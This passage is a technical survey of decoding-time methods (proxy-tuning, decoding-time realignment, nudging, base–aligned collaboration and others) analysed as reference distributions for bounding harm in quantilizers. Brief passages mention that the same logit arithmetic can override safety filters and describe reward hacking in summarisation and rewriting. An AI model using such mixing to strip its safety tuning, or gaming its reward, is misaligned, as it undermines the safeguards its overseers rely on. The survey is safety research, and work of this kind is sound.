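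Proxy-tuning worked less well for coding. Liu and colleagues used the small Llama-2 model, further trained on code, and measured how often at least one of ten sampled programs passed the tests. Proxy-tuning improved both large base models considerably, but in three of four comparisons the proxy-tuned model did worse than the small coding model alone. On one benchmark, the small model solved 53.6% of problems, the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model 50.6%, and a directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model 67.6%. Success within ten attempts is a rough measure of coverage, so a larger base model doesn't guarantee better coverage after this kind of transfer.

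Liu and colleagues compared the 13-billion-parameter base model's token probabilities with and without proxy-tuning. In mathematics, the probability of the chosen token rose more on the left side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, than on the right, where it states the result. On TruthfulQA, the words with the largest increases often belonged to phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". Style, reasoning habits and refusals therefore seem to carry over from a small model more readily than knowledge does.

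The correction can apparently also make a continuation almost certain even when the large base model gives it a very low probability. Liu and colleagues tuned a small model on GSM8K solutions, which end with the answer after four hash symbols. At least 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' solutions followed this format, though the large base models had not been tuned on it.

### What happens as α changes

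Liu and colleagues also varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. The share of true answers rose throughout, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4 and then fell, perhaps because stronger tuning leads the model to decline more questions. Both curves were smooth, and Liu and colleagues conclude that users could choose α to suit their needs.

The range includes values above 1, where the correction is stronger than the one the small model learned. Truthfulness didn't suddenly collapse at these values. However, a refusal contains no false claim, so some of the improvement in truthfulness may come from the same refusals that reduce informativeness. Neither measure is the one needed for a quantilizer, because the share of informative answers describes typical output rather than coverage, and the share of untrue answers includes many ordinary misconceptions along with any dangerous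 ones.

The best α varies in later work too. Zhang and colleagues tried five values between 0.5 and 1.5 on competition mathematics, and α = 1 gave the highest accuracy. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which also transferred reasoning skills, reports good results between 0.3 and 1.5 on another set of mathematics problems, with the peak at 0.5. Accuracy seems to change little over a fairly wide range of α. These sweeps didn't measure harm, so they don't show whether the same is true of harm.

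### Reasoning on newer models

The experiments of 2023 and 2024 mostly transferred a style of answering. Reasoning is a harder test because a model has to sustain a line of thought over thousands of tokens. Zhang and colleagues took Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't normally produce long reasoning, and guided it with two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one of them tuned to reason at length. Average accuracy on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding rose from 35.0% to 42.5%. The large model scored 60.2% when trained directly on 800,000 reasoning examples, so the small pair recovered about 30% of the improvement from direct training.

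Some of the gain came from abilities the small model already had. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the combination scored 19.2%, only slightly more than the small tuned model's 18.8%, while the large model scored 8.3%. On the science questions, the combination scored 41.8%, compared with 36.9% for the large model and 28.9% for the small one.

A larger small pair helped much more. With a 7-billion-parameter pair instead of the 1.5-billion one, accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 22.5% to 35.8%. Ouyang and colleagues found the same pattern with small models trained by reinforcement learning. They applied three pairs of different sizes to Qwen2.5-32B and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

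| | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 32B base model alone | 68.6% |
| With a 1.5B pair | 73.7% |
| With a 7B pair | 79.0% |
| With a 14B pair | 80.7% |
| 32B model trained directly | 81.3% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter pair may have done poorly partly because its training prompt differed from the test prompt. But the size difference seems to matter even without that mismatch. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter pair recovered 83.9% of the benefit of direct training in a 14-billion-parameter model but only 63.4% in the 32-billion-parameter one. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a large gap in ability may hinder the transfer. They also compared the logit changes that reinforcement learning produced in models of different sizes and found that the transfer worked better when those changes pointed in similar directions.

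They measured coverage, which is how often at least one of up to 32 sampled solutions to a problem was correct. On all six benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter base model with the 14-billion-parameter pair matched or beat the directly trained model. On some it also beat the base model. Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of solutions a model produces, and borrowing the change from another model may avoid some of this. A reference distribution should have this kind of advantage, but the experiment covered only mathematics and discarded the least likely tokens, up to a total probability of 5%.

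The changes were concentrated in a few tokens. When Ouyang and colleagues fed the directly trained model's solutions to the 32-billion-parameter base model, its top choice for the next token matched the trained model's about 95% of the time. Under their method, the KL divergence between the base model's prediction and the combined one usually stayed below 1, but it reached 837.9 at a token such as "check", where the model starts to verify its work. A value that large means the combination had practically ruled out the tokens the base model expected. Harm statistics collected from the large base model would therefore be a poor guide to the combination, even though the two agree on most tokens.

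Zhang and colleagues describe several ways the combination goes wrong. Sometimes it repeats the same derivation until it reaches the length limit. In a problem about a token game, it correctly worked out that a position was winning but then listed it as losing, which hid the pattern it needed. In another problem, it kept a wrong assumption after finding a contradiction. They attribute such failures to the interaction between the small model's push toward longer reasoning and the limits of the large model's knowledge. They suggest lowering α when the text starts to repeat.

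The small pair and the large model can also come from different families. Zhang and colleagues matched similar tokens between vocabularies and used the small Qwen pair to guide models from Meta, Ai2 and LG, raising accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 25.9 percentage points. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this matching by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 pair raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K from 55.3% to 76.6%, while the small tuned model alone scored 51.9%. Proxy-tuning thus still works on newer models, and a designer could choose a small pair for its safety training regardless of who made the large model.

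### Portable Reward Tuning

Running three models for every token takes a lot of computation. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number to two by training the reward directly. It adds the outputs of a second network, r, to the base model's log-probabilities and trains only r, so that the combined model fits the tuning data. To tune a different base model, it adds the same r to that model's log-probabilities. In tests with Llama, Qwen and Falcon models, it was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning on mathematics and instruction-following, with half the additional computation.

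Chijiwa and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the combined model changes when the base model is replaced. If the KL divergence between the old and new base models is at most ε, and the largest value of exp(r) is at most C times its mean, then the KL divergence between the old and new combined models is at most of order √ε. The same reward therefore produces a similar combined model if the two base models are similar and the reward has no extreme peaks.

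If the mean of exp(r) is over the base model's own outputs, exp(r) divided by that mean is the factor by which tuning multiplies an output's probability. C then limits this factor, as 1/q does for a quantilizer. But in a language model these outputs are single tokens, so the factors multiply over an answer, as they do when a quantilizer selects token by token.

The result is therefore a weaker safety guarantee than it may look. People usually change the base model because the new one is much more capable, and then ε may not be small. Even if ε is small, a bound on KL divergence alone does little to limit rare disasters. Chijiwa and colleagues tried a training penalty that makes the reward flatter, which would tend to lower C. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy and sometimes improved it, but its best strength depended on the task and the model.

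### Restraint learned by a weaker model

In all these methods, everything that makes the large model safer comes from the small pair. For the version of the formula that covers whole answers, the expected harm is

Σ P_large(y) · (p1(y)/p0(y))^α · c(y) / Z

where c(y) is the harm of answer y. The small tuned model's own expected harm is Σ p0(y) · (p1(y)/p0(y)) · c(y). At α = 1 the two sums use the same ratios, but they weight them differently. The small model's safety record depends on the answers that the small base model tends to give, whereas the combination's safety depends on the answers that the large base model tends to give.

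For example, suppose 1% of a large base model's answers to some chemistry question contain accurate instructions for making a poison. The small base model doesn't know the chemistry and produces such an answer once in a million times. If tuning never discouraged such answers, the small tuned model produces them at the same rate and looks very safe in tests. But the ratio of the small tuned model's probability to the small base model's is then 1 for the harmful answer, so the combination keeps the large model's 1% before normalisation. Raising α doesn't help, because 1 to any power is still 1. If the correction lowers the weight of most other answers, normalisation can push the harmful share above 1%.

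This example assumes that the small tuned model judges the answer by its content, which it often doesn't need to do. A small model can learn to refuse a request for poison without knowing how to make any, and phrases such as "I cannot provide" were among those that proxy-tuning promoted most. That would explain how a 7-billion-parameter pair could reduce a 70-billion-parameter model's toxicity on ToxiGen from 67.4% to 0.0%. The prompts are openly hateful statements, which a small model can easily recognise.

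The approach is more doubtful when harm lies in details that only the large model can produce or recognise, such as a subtle security flaw in a program or a persuasive but false medical argument. In the reasoning experiments, which didn't measure harm, a 1.5-billion-parameter pair transferred much less mathematical skill to a 32-billion-parameter model than a larger pair did. If spotting subtle harm requires similar skill, a small pair would probably transfer less of that too.

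One possible remedy is to train the small model on the large model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues did this for reasoning, using 10,000 pairs that each matched a correct solution from one model with an incorrect solution from the other. Accuracy on one mathematics benchmark rose from 62.2% to 63.7%. Training only on pairs in which the small model was right gave 57.2%, so the small model also needed examples of what the large model already did well. The training used only mathematics problems, and accuracy on coding fell from 54.1% to 52.4%. Training on the large model's harmful answers might work similarly, but it would probably have to cover each kind of harm separately.

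The same arithmetic can make a model more dangerous. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that used it to override a model's safety filters. A reference distribution built this way is therefore only as trustworthy as the pair of small models, and anyone who can replace that pair can change the reference without changing the large model's weights.

A designer could instead limit what the small pair does. *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) has a small aligned model write the first few tokens and leaves the rest of the answer to the large base model. The small model has no further influence, so this method relies on a good opening to keep the rest of the answer aligned. A designer could also keep the large base model unchanged as the reference and use the small pair only to rank complete answers. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), which extends the transfer of implicit rewards to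 flow models (a type of image generator), mentions an existing method that re-ranks candidates this way. A quantilizer could use the same ranking, but its bound would then depend on the large base model's own rate of harm. On prompts like those in ToxiGen, where that rate is 67.4%, the bound would be useless.

Using the three-model mixture as the reference avoids this problem only if the mixture rarely produces harmful answers, and the published results can't establish that. Liu and colleagues always took the most probable token in the ToxiGen test, so their 0.0% doesn't measure how often random sampling would produce a toxic answer. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random samples with no harmful answers. Changing α, the small pair or the large model produces a new distribution, which would need a new set of samples.

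## Decoding-time realignment: the scale as a strength of regularization

Unlike proxy-tuning, decoding-time realignment needs only two models, a starting model and the version tuned from it. It averages their logits, giving the tuned model weight λ. In 2024, Liu and colleagues (a different team from those behind DExperts and proxy-tuning) proved that, under certain conditions, changing λ is equivalent to retraining the model with a different KL penalty. This equivalence is the best argument that λ is a principled way to control the strength of regularization.

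The method's original purpose was to save computation. Trainers usually look for a good penalty strength β by training the same model several times with different values of β. With logit mixing, they can train it once and try other strengths while generating text, although they must run two models for every token.

### The theorem

The proof starts from the closed-form solution for maximising reward with a KL penalty. Here p0 is the model that training started from, p1 is the tuned model and r is the reward.

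1. If training with strength β succeeds completely, p1(y) = p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
2. Rearranging gives exp(r(y)/β) = Z · p1(y)/p0(y).
3. With strength β/λ, the best model would be proportional to p0(y) · exp(λ·r(y)/β), which equals p0(y) · [exp(r(y)/β)]^λ.
4. Replacing the bracket with Z · p1(y)/p0(y) gives p0(y) · Z^λ · (p1(y)/p0(y))^λ. Z^λ is the same for every answer, so it cancels on normalising and leaves p0(y)^(1−λ) · p1(y)^λ.

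This is the geometric mixture. The reward has dropped out of the formula, so the mixture can be computed without knowing it. The penalty doubles at λ = 0.5, halves at λ = 2, and is infinite at λ = 0, where the mixture is the starting model.

In the example of the noisy neighbour, tuning changed the logits of "talk", "move" and "poison" from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 1 and −2. If β was 1, rewards of 2, 0 and −2 would explain the change. Training on the same rewards with β = 0.5 would double their effect and give logits of 6, 1 and −4, or probabilities of 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. The geometric mixture at λ = 2 gives the same probabilities.

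The theorem also makes the odds between any two answers a and b predictable:

log(p_λ(a)/p_λ(b)) = log(p0(a)/p0(b)) + (λ/β)·(r(a) − r(b))

As λ rises, the odds shift steadily towards the answer with the higher reward. But they start from the odds in p0, so even a perfectly trained model can prefer the worse answer, as *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2025) points out. Suppose p0 makes a bad answer 1,000 times as likely as a good one, the good answer's reward is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.1. At λ = 1 the bad answer is still almost seven times as likely, and the good one becomes more likely only when λ passes about 1.4.

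For any given KL divergence from the starting model, one of these mixtures achieves the highest possible average reward. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) note in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that changing the strength of the tilt traces out the whole trade-off between reward and divergence. The average reward also never falls as λ rises, because its rate of change is the variance of the reward under the mixture, divided by β. Neither result applies to harm unless the reward measures harm accurately.

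### A compromise between two models

For λ between 0 and 1, the geometric mixture has a second description that involves no reward and no training. Of all distributions q, it is the one that minimises

(1−λ)·KL(q ‖ p0) + λ·KL(q ‖ p1)

This expression equals KL(q ‖ p_λ) − log Z, where Z is now the mixture's normaliser. The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q is the mixture, so the mixture minimises the expression. Grosse, Maddison and Salakhutdinov used this description in *Annealing Between Distributions by Averaging Moments* to study a statistical method that moves gradually from an easy distribution to a difficult one. *Annealed Importance Sampling with q-Paths* (2020) makes explicit that the minimum is over arbitrary distributions. The result therefore applies to any base model and any tuned model.

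The weighted sum becomes large if q often produces answers that one of the models almost never gives. The mixture therefore concentrates on answers that are likely under both models, which Grosse and colleagues call the "intersection". The two models may share few likely answers, which could weaken the safety benefit of letting either model rule out an answer. Grosse (2013) warns in *Geometric means of distributions* that when two distributions disagree, their geometric mean is small everywhere. Normalising then scales up whatever is left.

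In this invented example, the base model nearly always continues a prompt in the style of a web page, and the tuned model nearly always answers as an assistant. Both models give the same harmful answer 1% of the time.

| | Base model | Tuned model | Geometric mixture, λ = 0.5 | Arithmetic mixture, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-page text | 98.99% | 0.01% | 33.3% | 49.5% |
| Assistant's answer | 0.01% | 98.99% | 33.3% | 49.5% |
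| Harmful answer | 1% | 1% | 33.4% | 1% |

The geometric mixture gives the harmful answer a third of the time because it is the only answer on which the models agree. This happens even if every condition of the theorem holds. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the average reward rises, as it must, but the rate of harm rises from 1% to 33% and then falls. Low harm at both ends of the scale therefore doesn't guarantee low harm in between. It does for the arithmetic mixture, because that mixture's rate of harm always lies between those of the two models.

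### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires training to reach the exact optimum. Real training runs for a limited number of steps and at best ends near that optimum. If training has made a good answer less likely than it would be at the optimum, the shortfall has the same effect in the mixture as a low reward, and a larger λ makes the answer even less likely.

It also requires p0 to be the model that the KL penalty refers to. For Liu and colleagues this is usually a supervised fine-tuned model, meaning a pretrained model that has been trained to imitate example answers. They say that pretrained models may also be used, and they suggest pairing the published base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 or Mistral 7B. Such a pair does not meet this condition if the chat model went through supervised fine-tuning before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward or KL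 penalty, and preference training then measures its penalty from the fine-tuned model, not the base model.

Writing p_s for the supervised model shows what λ does in this case. If preference training reached its optimum, the mixture of the pretrained and chat models is proportional to

p0^(1−λ) · p_s^λ · exp(λ·r/β)

Mixing the base and instruction-tuned logits still solves a KL-penalised problem with strength β/λ, but the reference in that problem is a mixture of the pretrained and supervised models that changes with λ. Lowering λ strengthens the penalty and also moves the reference towards the pretrained model. Further rounds of training add rewards, each with its own β, and a single λ scales them all, although a round without a KL penalty has no β to rescale.

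Any such pair still has an implicit reward, but perhaps not the intended one. For a pretrained model and a chat model, the reward favors the assistant's tone and layout as well as its caution. The corresponding β is also arbitrary, so although λ = 0.5 still halves the weight on that reward, it doesn't correspond to any penalty strength that a trainer chose.

The theorem applies to distributions over complete answers, but Liu and colleagues normalise at each token, which they call an approximation. Wang and colleagues describe a way to approximate the mixture over complete answers. For a base and a tuned model, the program would draw n complete answers from p0 and select one with probability proportional to (p1/p0)^λ. The KL divergence between the exact mixture and this procedure's output distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n, though n may have to be very large if the two models differ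 a lot.

### Comparisons with retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested the approximation by training models at several penalty strengths and comparing them with mixtures at the matching λ. In the simplest test, a small T5 model summarised news articles. The reward was 0 for summaries with a length from 40 to 50 and −1 for all others. They trained one model with β = 0.1 and varied λ. The mixtures got about the same reward as the retrained models and produced similar distributions of lengths.

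Length is a poor measure of a summary's quality, since a model can earn full reward by copying the article and stopping at the right point. PaLM 2, used as a judge, rated summaries from both the mixtures and the retrained models lower as λ and the length reward rose. The approximation thus reproduced the side effects of optimising a bad reward as well as the reward itself, as a substitute for retraining should.

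A more realistic test used Reddit posts and a reward model trained on people's preferences between summaries. Liu and colleagues again trained with β = 0.1, then set λ to 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both sets of results showed that a weaker penalty than the original would improve the summaries. When the researchers repeated the test with a model trained by direct preference optimization, the mixtures' results indicated that a stronger penalty would be better, and they again correlated with the results of retraining.

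The mixtures did less well when Liu and colleagues checked how often each model gave a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people had preferred. They matched the retrained models at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the approximation failing beyond λ = 1. This measure matters more for a reference distribution than the win rate does, because it uses the probabilities directly, while a win rate only compares typical outputs.

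Their last comparison involved Zephyr-7b, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. They varied λ from 0 to 2 and scored the answers on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. Scores peaked near λ = 1 but were almost as high at 0.5. They therefore retrained the model with twice the original penalty. It scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original, and did much better at mathematics:

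| Version of Zephyr-7b | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only (λ = 0) | 43.6 | 36.5 |
| Retrained with double the penalty (λ = 0.5) | 54.7 | 30.0 |
| Original tuned model (λ = 1) | 57.5 | 12.7 |

The retrained model kept about 80% of the gain in truthfulness and suffered only about 27% of the loss in mathematics. An intermediate λ would be useful if mixtures showed the same pattern, because it would keep most of the benefit of tuning and avoid most of the loss. But the middle row shows a retrained model, and the mixture only helped to choose it. Mathematics scores are also a rough proxy for coverage, and none of these experiments measured rare harm.

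### Two illustrations

In one of two examples given without measurements, Liu and colleagues asked mixtures of the Zephyr models how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the answer was a list of steps. At λ = 1/6 it included a disclaimer about not condoning crime, followed by a general overview. At λ = 1 the answer advised against making the card, and at λ = 10 it did the same in garbled text with words run together. The answer at λ = 1/6 suggests that, as λ rises, a disclaimer can appear before the harmful content disappears, so a test that only looked for cautious phrases would overrate a low λ. The example covers a single prompt, and the sampling settings discarded unlikely tokens.

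In the other example, a PaLM 2 model had to turn a list of arguments for and against cancelling student debt into prose without adding anything. Its reward penalised invented content. At λ = 0.011 the model added claims that were not in the list, such as one about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2 it kept to the arguments, and at λ = 5 it copied them word for word, with stray characters between them.

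Liu and colleagues interpret the copying as reward hacking, since a copy adds no new claims. The stray characters are harder to explain. A model retrained with such a weak penalty might produce them too, or they might come from extrapolating the logits. Liu and colleagues show no retrained model for this task, so we can't tell from this example which is the cause.

### Later tests on language models

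Some, but not all, newer models tolerate some degree of extrapolation. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared the mixture at λ = 2 with models they had trained in the usual way, first on dialogues and then by direct preference optimization. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, as scored by another language model.

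| | Supervised model (λ = 0) | Preference-trained model (λ = 1) | Mixture, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.8% | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 2.0% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 45.5% | 58.0% |

The two larger models also improved on MT-Bench, while the two smaller ones got worse. Such results depend on the β used in training, because a model trained with too strong a penalty can benefit more from λ above 1.

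In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) looked at abilities that preference training wasn't meant to change. To avoid running two models, they added one trainable layer at the bottom of a network and combined the logits computed with and without it. For Qwen2.5-7B, increasing λ from 0 to 2 steadily raised the TruthfulQA score from 56.4 to 61.1 and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 82.2% to 65.5%. For Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K accuracy instead rose from 57.0% to 60.7% at λ = 1, then fell to 54.7% at λ = 2.

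The Qwen model's replies to follow-up questions showed a different pattern, scoring 7.01 on MT-Bench at λ = 0, 7.53 at λ = 0.5, 6.70 at λ = 1 and 5.58 at λ = 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to preference data that contained only single exchanges. More supervised training on longer dialogues made the decline much smaller. Keeping λ at 2 for the first reply and lowering it to 0.3 for the follow-up gave a score of 7.71, better than any fixed setting that they tried. The theorem can't predict whether λ helps or hurts an ability, because that depends on what the tuning data covered.

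The mixture can also serve as a teacher for a single new model. *Flexible Realignment* applies this to two reasoning models with 1.5 billion parameters, one of which had learned to solve mathematics problems with shorter reasoning. The student, trained on the mixture's token probabilities, used fewer tokens as λ increased, with 17% fewer than the starting model at λ = 0.5 and 51% fewer at λ = 10. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems peaked at 41.3% for λ = 1.5 and fell to 29.6% for λ = 10, slightly below the starting model's 30.0%. Such a student is useful for a quantilizer because multiplying the student's own token probabilities gives an exact probability for each answer, although the student only imitates the mixture.

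Berdoz and colleagues take the scale to its extreme by applying the contrastive-decoding score, with its plausibility cut-off, to a tuned model and its starting model. On all six datasets, a separate reward model scored the outputs higher than those from ordinary decoding of the tuned model. But the method, like the original contrastive decoding, doesn't sample, so it can't supply a reference distribution.

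Wang and colleagues instead drop the requirement that the two weights add up to 1. In their method, a designer collects sample answers, scores them with a trusted measure and adjusts the weights to maximise the average score. Sometimes the best weights are infinite, which would make the model always give the same answer, so the method can include a penalty on large weights. This sets the scale systematically, but it relies on labelled examples for the task rather than a formula.

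### Diffusion models

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution. The geometric mixture of two Gaussians is another Gaussian, so each step can sample from the mixture exactly. If the two have the same variance, the mixture does too, and its mean is (1−λ) times the starting model's mean plus λ times the tuned model's. As with tokens, mixing each step separately only approximates a mixture over complete images.

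Manujith and colleagues limit their theorem to λ between 0 and 1. If the two models have unequal variances, a larger λ can make the formula give a negative variance, which no distribution can have. They suggest this as a reason why images deteriorate when λ exceeds 1. But their theorem assumes the two models have equal variances, which rules out this problem, so some other cause seems likely.

They tuned Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, at six penalty strengths and used the model with β = 2,000 to approximate the others. The table shows average scores from PickScore, which predicts people's preferences between images.

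| β to imitate | λ | Retrained model | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |

The errors are well under 1% for λ below 1, but the retrained models in that range hardly differ from one another, so the test is easy to pass. At λ = 2 the mixture scored worse than the original model's 0.2313, although the model retrained at that strength did not. A designer relying on the mixture would have wrongly concluded that the weaker penalty was harmful.

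Mixing can partly reverse overoptimisation. Manujith and colleagues took a model trained with β = 250, whose images had exaggerated colours and contrast, and mixed it with the starting model to imitate β = 2,000. They compared the images with those of a model actually trained at β = 2,000, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two sets of images are more similar. Mixing reduced the distance from 73.0 to 50.7. Some of the remaining distance may be due to the small sample of 1,000 prompts. They also caution that the images can look different from a retrained model's even when the average scores match. Matching averages can't establish the probabilities of particular outputs, which a bound on harm depends on.

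## Conformative decoding and base–aligned collaboration: recovering the base model's variety

Lowering λ below 1 moves a tuned model partway back towards its base model. If tuning has made some good answers rare, this might make them common enough to find by sampling. Conformative decoding and base–aligned collaboration both use a base model this way, mainly for creative writing and other open-ended requests. Their evaluations measured the variety and average quality of the answers, whereas a quantilizer needs coverage of good answers and a low rate of harm.

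### How much variety tuning removes

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3-8B with its tuned version on open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sampled ten answers to each request, then used a classifier to group answers with the same meaning and a reward model to score the answers' quality.

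| | Distinct groups among ten answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Tuned model | 2.58 | 7.62 |

In one of their examples, from a set of simpler requests, the tuned model was asked to "name one reputed job" and answered "data scientist" seven times out of ten and "pilot" the other three. The base model gave a few lists of jobs, but it also wrote an anecdote about a film actress and several school exercises. All of these add to the measured variety, whether or not they answer the question.

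Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied stories, for which variety is more clearly desirable. They took 53 prompts from a Reddit forum where people suggest story ideas for others to write. Each prompt had at least 50 human-written stories, collected before language models were widely used. The researchers tested five pairs of base and tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each model wrote 50 stories per prompt. Base models often fail to produce a story, so every attempt began with the first 20 tokens of a different human story. These openings add some variety, so the experiment may understate the difference between base and tuned models.

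Tuning reduced variety in both wording and meaning in all five pairs. It also raised precision, the share of generated stories that closely resemble a human one. But it lowered recall, the share of human stories that closely resemble a generated one, so the tuned models covered a narrower range of human stories. Using their chat format generally narrowed the range further.

The developers of the two OLMo models in the study had also released versions from intermediate stages of tuning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety somewhat, and direct preference optimization reduced it much more. A final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made little difference. This suggests a designer could recover much of the lost variety by mixing the preference-trained model with the supervised one, as Liu and colleagues usually do in decoding-time realignment. The supervised model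 already follows instructions, so this mixture should produce fewer irrelevant answers than one that includes the base model.

### Conformative decoding

Conformative decoding is a geometric mixture restricted to tokens that the tuned model considers likely. At each step, the program finds the tuned model's nucleus, the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. It scores each token in this set by

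λ·log p1 + (1−λ)·log p0

and gives all other tokens a probability of zero. Peeperkorn and colleagues write γ for λ and say that a higher γ would increase diversity. In their formula, however, γ is the weight on the tuned model, so raising it should generally reduce diversity. They tested only γ = 0.5, where both models have equal weight, so the mistake doesn't affect their results.

The nucleus matters a great deal, as the example of the noisy neighbour shows. The last two rows use λ = 0.5.

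| | talk | move | poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Tuned model | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Geometric mixture, λ = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Conformative decoding, 95% nucleus | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Conformative decoding, 99% nucleus | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0 |

The tuned model gives "talk" slightly more than 95%, so the 95% nucleus contains nothing else. The base model then has no influence, however small λ is, and the output is less varied than the tuned model's output without truncation. With a 99% nucleus, the method brings back "move" and excludes "poison", as a safety-minded designer would hope. But the nucleus, like the cut-off in contrastive decoding, selects tokens by probability, not harm, so it could also exclude a harmless token and keep a harmful one.

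Conformative decoding significantly increased variety within each prompt for four of the five pairs, compared with the tuned model under the same truncation. Precision stayed about the same or rose slightly. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost some variety of wording. It had lost the least variety in tuning, so there may have been less to recover. When the researchers pooled the stories from all prompts, recall improved for all five pairs.

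Peeperkorn and colleagues call the gains modest and attribute this to the truncation. In early trials, they mixed the models first and truncated afterwards, which increased variety more but often produced poor text. This is a bad sign for a reference distribution, which ideally wouldn't truncate at all. Mitchell and colleagues did get usable text from emulated fine-tuning without truncation, so the difficulty may depend on how much weight the base model has.

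### Nudging

A program can choose which of the two models writes each word instead of blending their probabilities. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) does this to improve large base models using small tuned ones. The base model writes until its most probable next token has a probability below a threshold, usually 30% or 40%. The small tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues.

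The method relies on base models being uncertain at the points where tuning changes their behaviour. Fei and colleagues checked this by comparing the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 with its chat version on mathematics problems. The base model gave its top token a probability below 50% at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the two models clearly disagreed. The tuned model mostly supplies formatting and transitions, such as "Great" or "Here", while the base model supplies most of the facts and reasoning.

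In the main tests, only about 10% of the tokens came from the small model. With the 7-billion-parameter chat model's help, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 averaged 57.9% on 11 benchmarks. The base model scored 33.8% alone, the small chat model 42.5% and the large chat model 56.7%. On a smaller sample of the same benchmarks, Fei and colleagues compared nudging with proxy-tuning and with an arithmetic mixture, which averaged the two models' probabilities for their top five tokens:

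| | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mixture | 48.0% | 65.9% | 36.9% |
| Proxy-tuning | 53.2% | 61.2% | 36.3% |
| Nudging | 58.0% | 70.9% | 42.0% |

Choosing between models thus gave higher accuracy than combining their probabilities. But Fei and colleagues always took the most probable token, so their results don't measure the range of answers a model can give.

### Base–aligned collaboration

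Wang and colleagues use the same uncertainty signal in the opposite way. In one of their rules, the base model writes the next word when its top token's probability is below the threshold, and the tuned model writes it otherwise. They treat uncertainty as an opportunity for variety, whereas Fei and colleagues treat it as a sign that the base model needs help. Raising the threshold gives more words to the base model, so the threshold plays a similar role to 1−λ.

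In their best rule, the tuned model writes punctuation and formatting, and the uncertainty rule decides which model writes the rest. A few other rules help keep the text coherent. The tuned model always writes the first token, the models switch only between words, and an answer can end only when the tuned model's top prediction is to end it.

A rule like this doesn't let the tuned model block a harmful word. Suppose the noisy-neighbour sentence comes up in the middle of an answer, and the base model's top token has a probability of 66.5%. With a threshold of 0.6, the next word comes from the tuned model, and "poison" has a probability of 0.2%. With a threshold of 0.7, the word comes from the base model, and the probability is 9.0%. In the geometric mixture at λ = 0.5 it is 1.6%, because the tuned model still has some influence. Wang and colleagues do discard the least likely tokens, up to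 a total probability of 10%, which would remove "poison" here but not if its probability were 11%. Averaged over many words, variety may change smoothly with the threshold, but the probability of a particular harmful answer can jump.

### Results against mixtures and other baselines

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on simple open-ended requests, real conversations and story writing. They varied each method's main setting, such as the threshold or the sampling temperature, and plotted diversity against quality. They measured the area under each curve, scaled to a maximum of 1, and averaged it over 22 combinations of diversity and quality measures. They call this area "Coverage", but it isn't the probability of good answers.

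| | Average area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Base model, varying temperature | 0.098 |
| Tuned model, varying temperature | 0.186 |
| Nudging | 0.261 |
| Base–aligned collaboration | 0.403 |

The advantage over nudging was large on the simple requests (0.474 against 0.176) but small on real conversations (0.463 against 0.408). With Olmo2 models on the simple requests, nudging had the larger area (0.281 against 0.236).

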